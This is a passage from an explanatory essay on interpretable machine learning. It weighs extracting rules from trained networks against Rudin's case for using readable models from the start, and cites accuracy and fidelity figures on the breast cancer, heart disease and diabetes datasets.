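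A condition may compare two features with each other or raise one to a power, so five conditions can be harder to read than five simple thresholds. The paper also describes its condition counts as averages over ten runs, but ten whole numbers can't average 102.89, so at least one run must be missing from that figure. Neither problem could explain a reduction of more than 90%.

### Why explain the network at all?

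Cynthia Rudin rejects the idea of explaining an opaque model when the stakes are high. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) makes this argument:

1. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model.
2. An imperfect explanation is wrong about the model in some cases, and users may not know which ones.
3. For tabular data with meaningful features, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones.
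4. High-stakes decisions of this kind should therefore use a readable model from the start.

NeuroRule's own results offer some support. With the reward for short rule sets, EVOTER learned directly from the true diagnoses, without using the network. Across all three splits of the breast cancer and heart disease data, its accuracy on ordinary patients was within 0.6 percentage points of NeuroRule's. For these two datasets, anyone who just wants short, accurate rules could skip the network. Bayesian Rule Learning also learns small, readable rule sets directly from data.

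The usual reply is that readable models are sometimes not accurate enough, which is why Sushil and colleagues explain a trained model instead. On breast cancer at the 80% split, EVOTER's short rules correctly classified 95.3% of ordinary patients, while the network correctly classified all of them. A network can also help build the readable model that Rudin recommends, since the trees Craven and Shavlik extracted from networks were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data.

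People who need an explanation may also be unable to replace the model, as when an auditor has to assess a system that a bank already uses. Kodavanti and colleagues point out that the original training data may no longer be available. They tested this situation by generating random inputs and using the network to label them. On breast cancer data, fidelity for ordinary patients fell only from 94.7% to 92.7%.

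Rudin's first premise is also too strong for Bayesian networks, because there can be good reasons to keep a network even when one of its tasks has an exact explanation. The exact decision diagram for university admissions couldn't replace the network when an exam result was missing or someone wanted a probability.

A model made of rules has no fidelity problem, because the rules are the model, but they may still be unreadable. Without the reward for short rule sets, EVOTER's rules for diabetes averaged 150.6 conditions.
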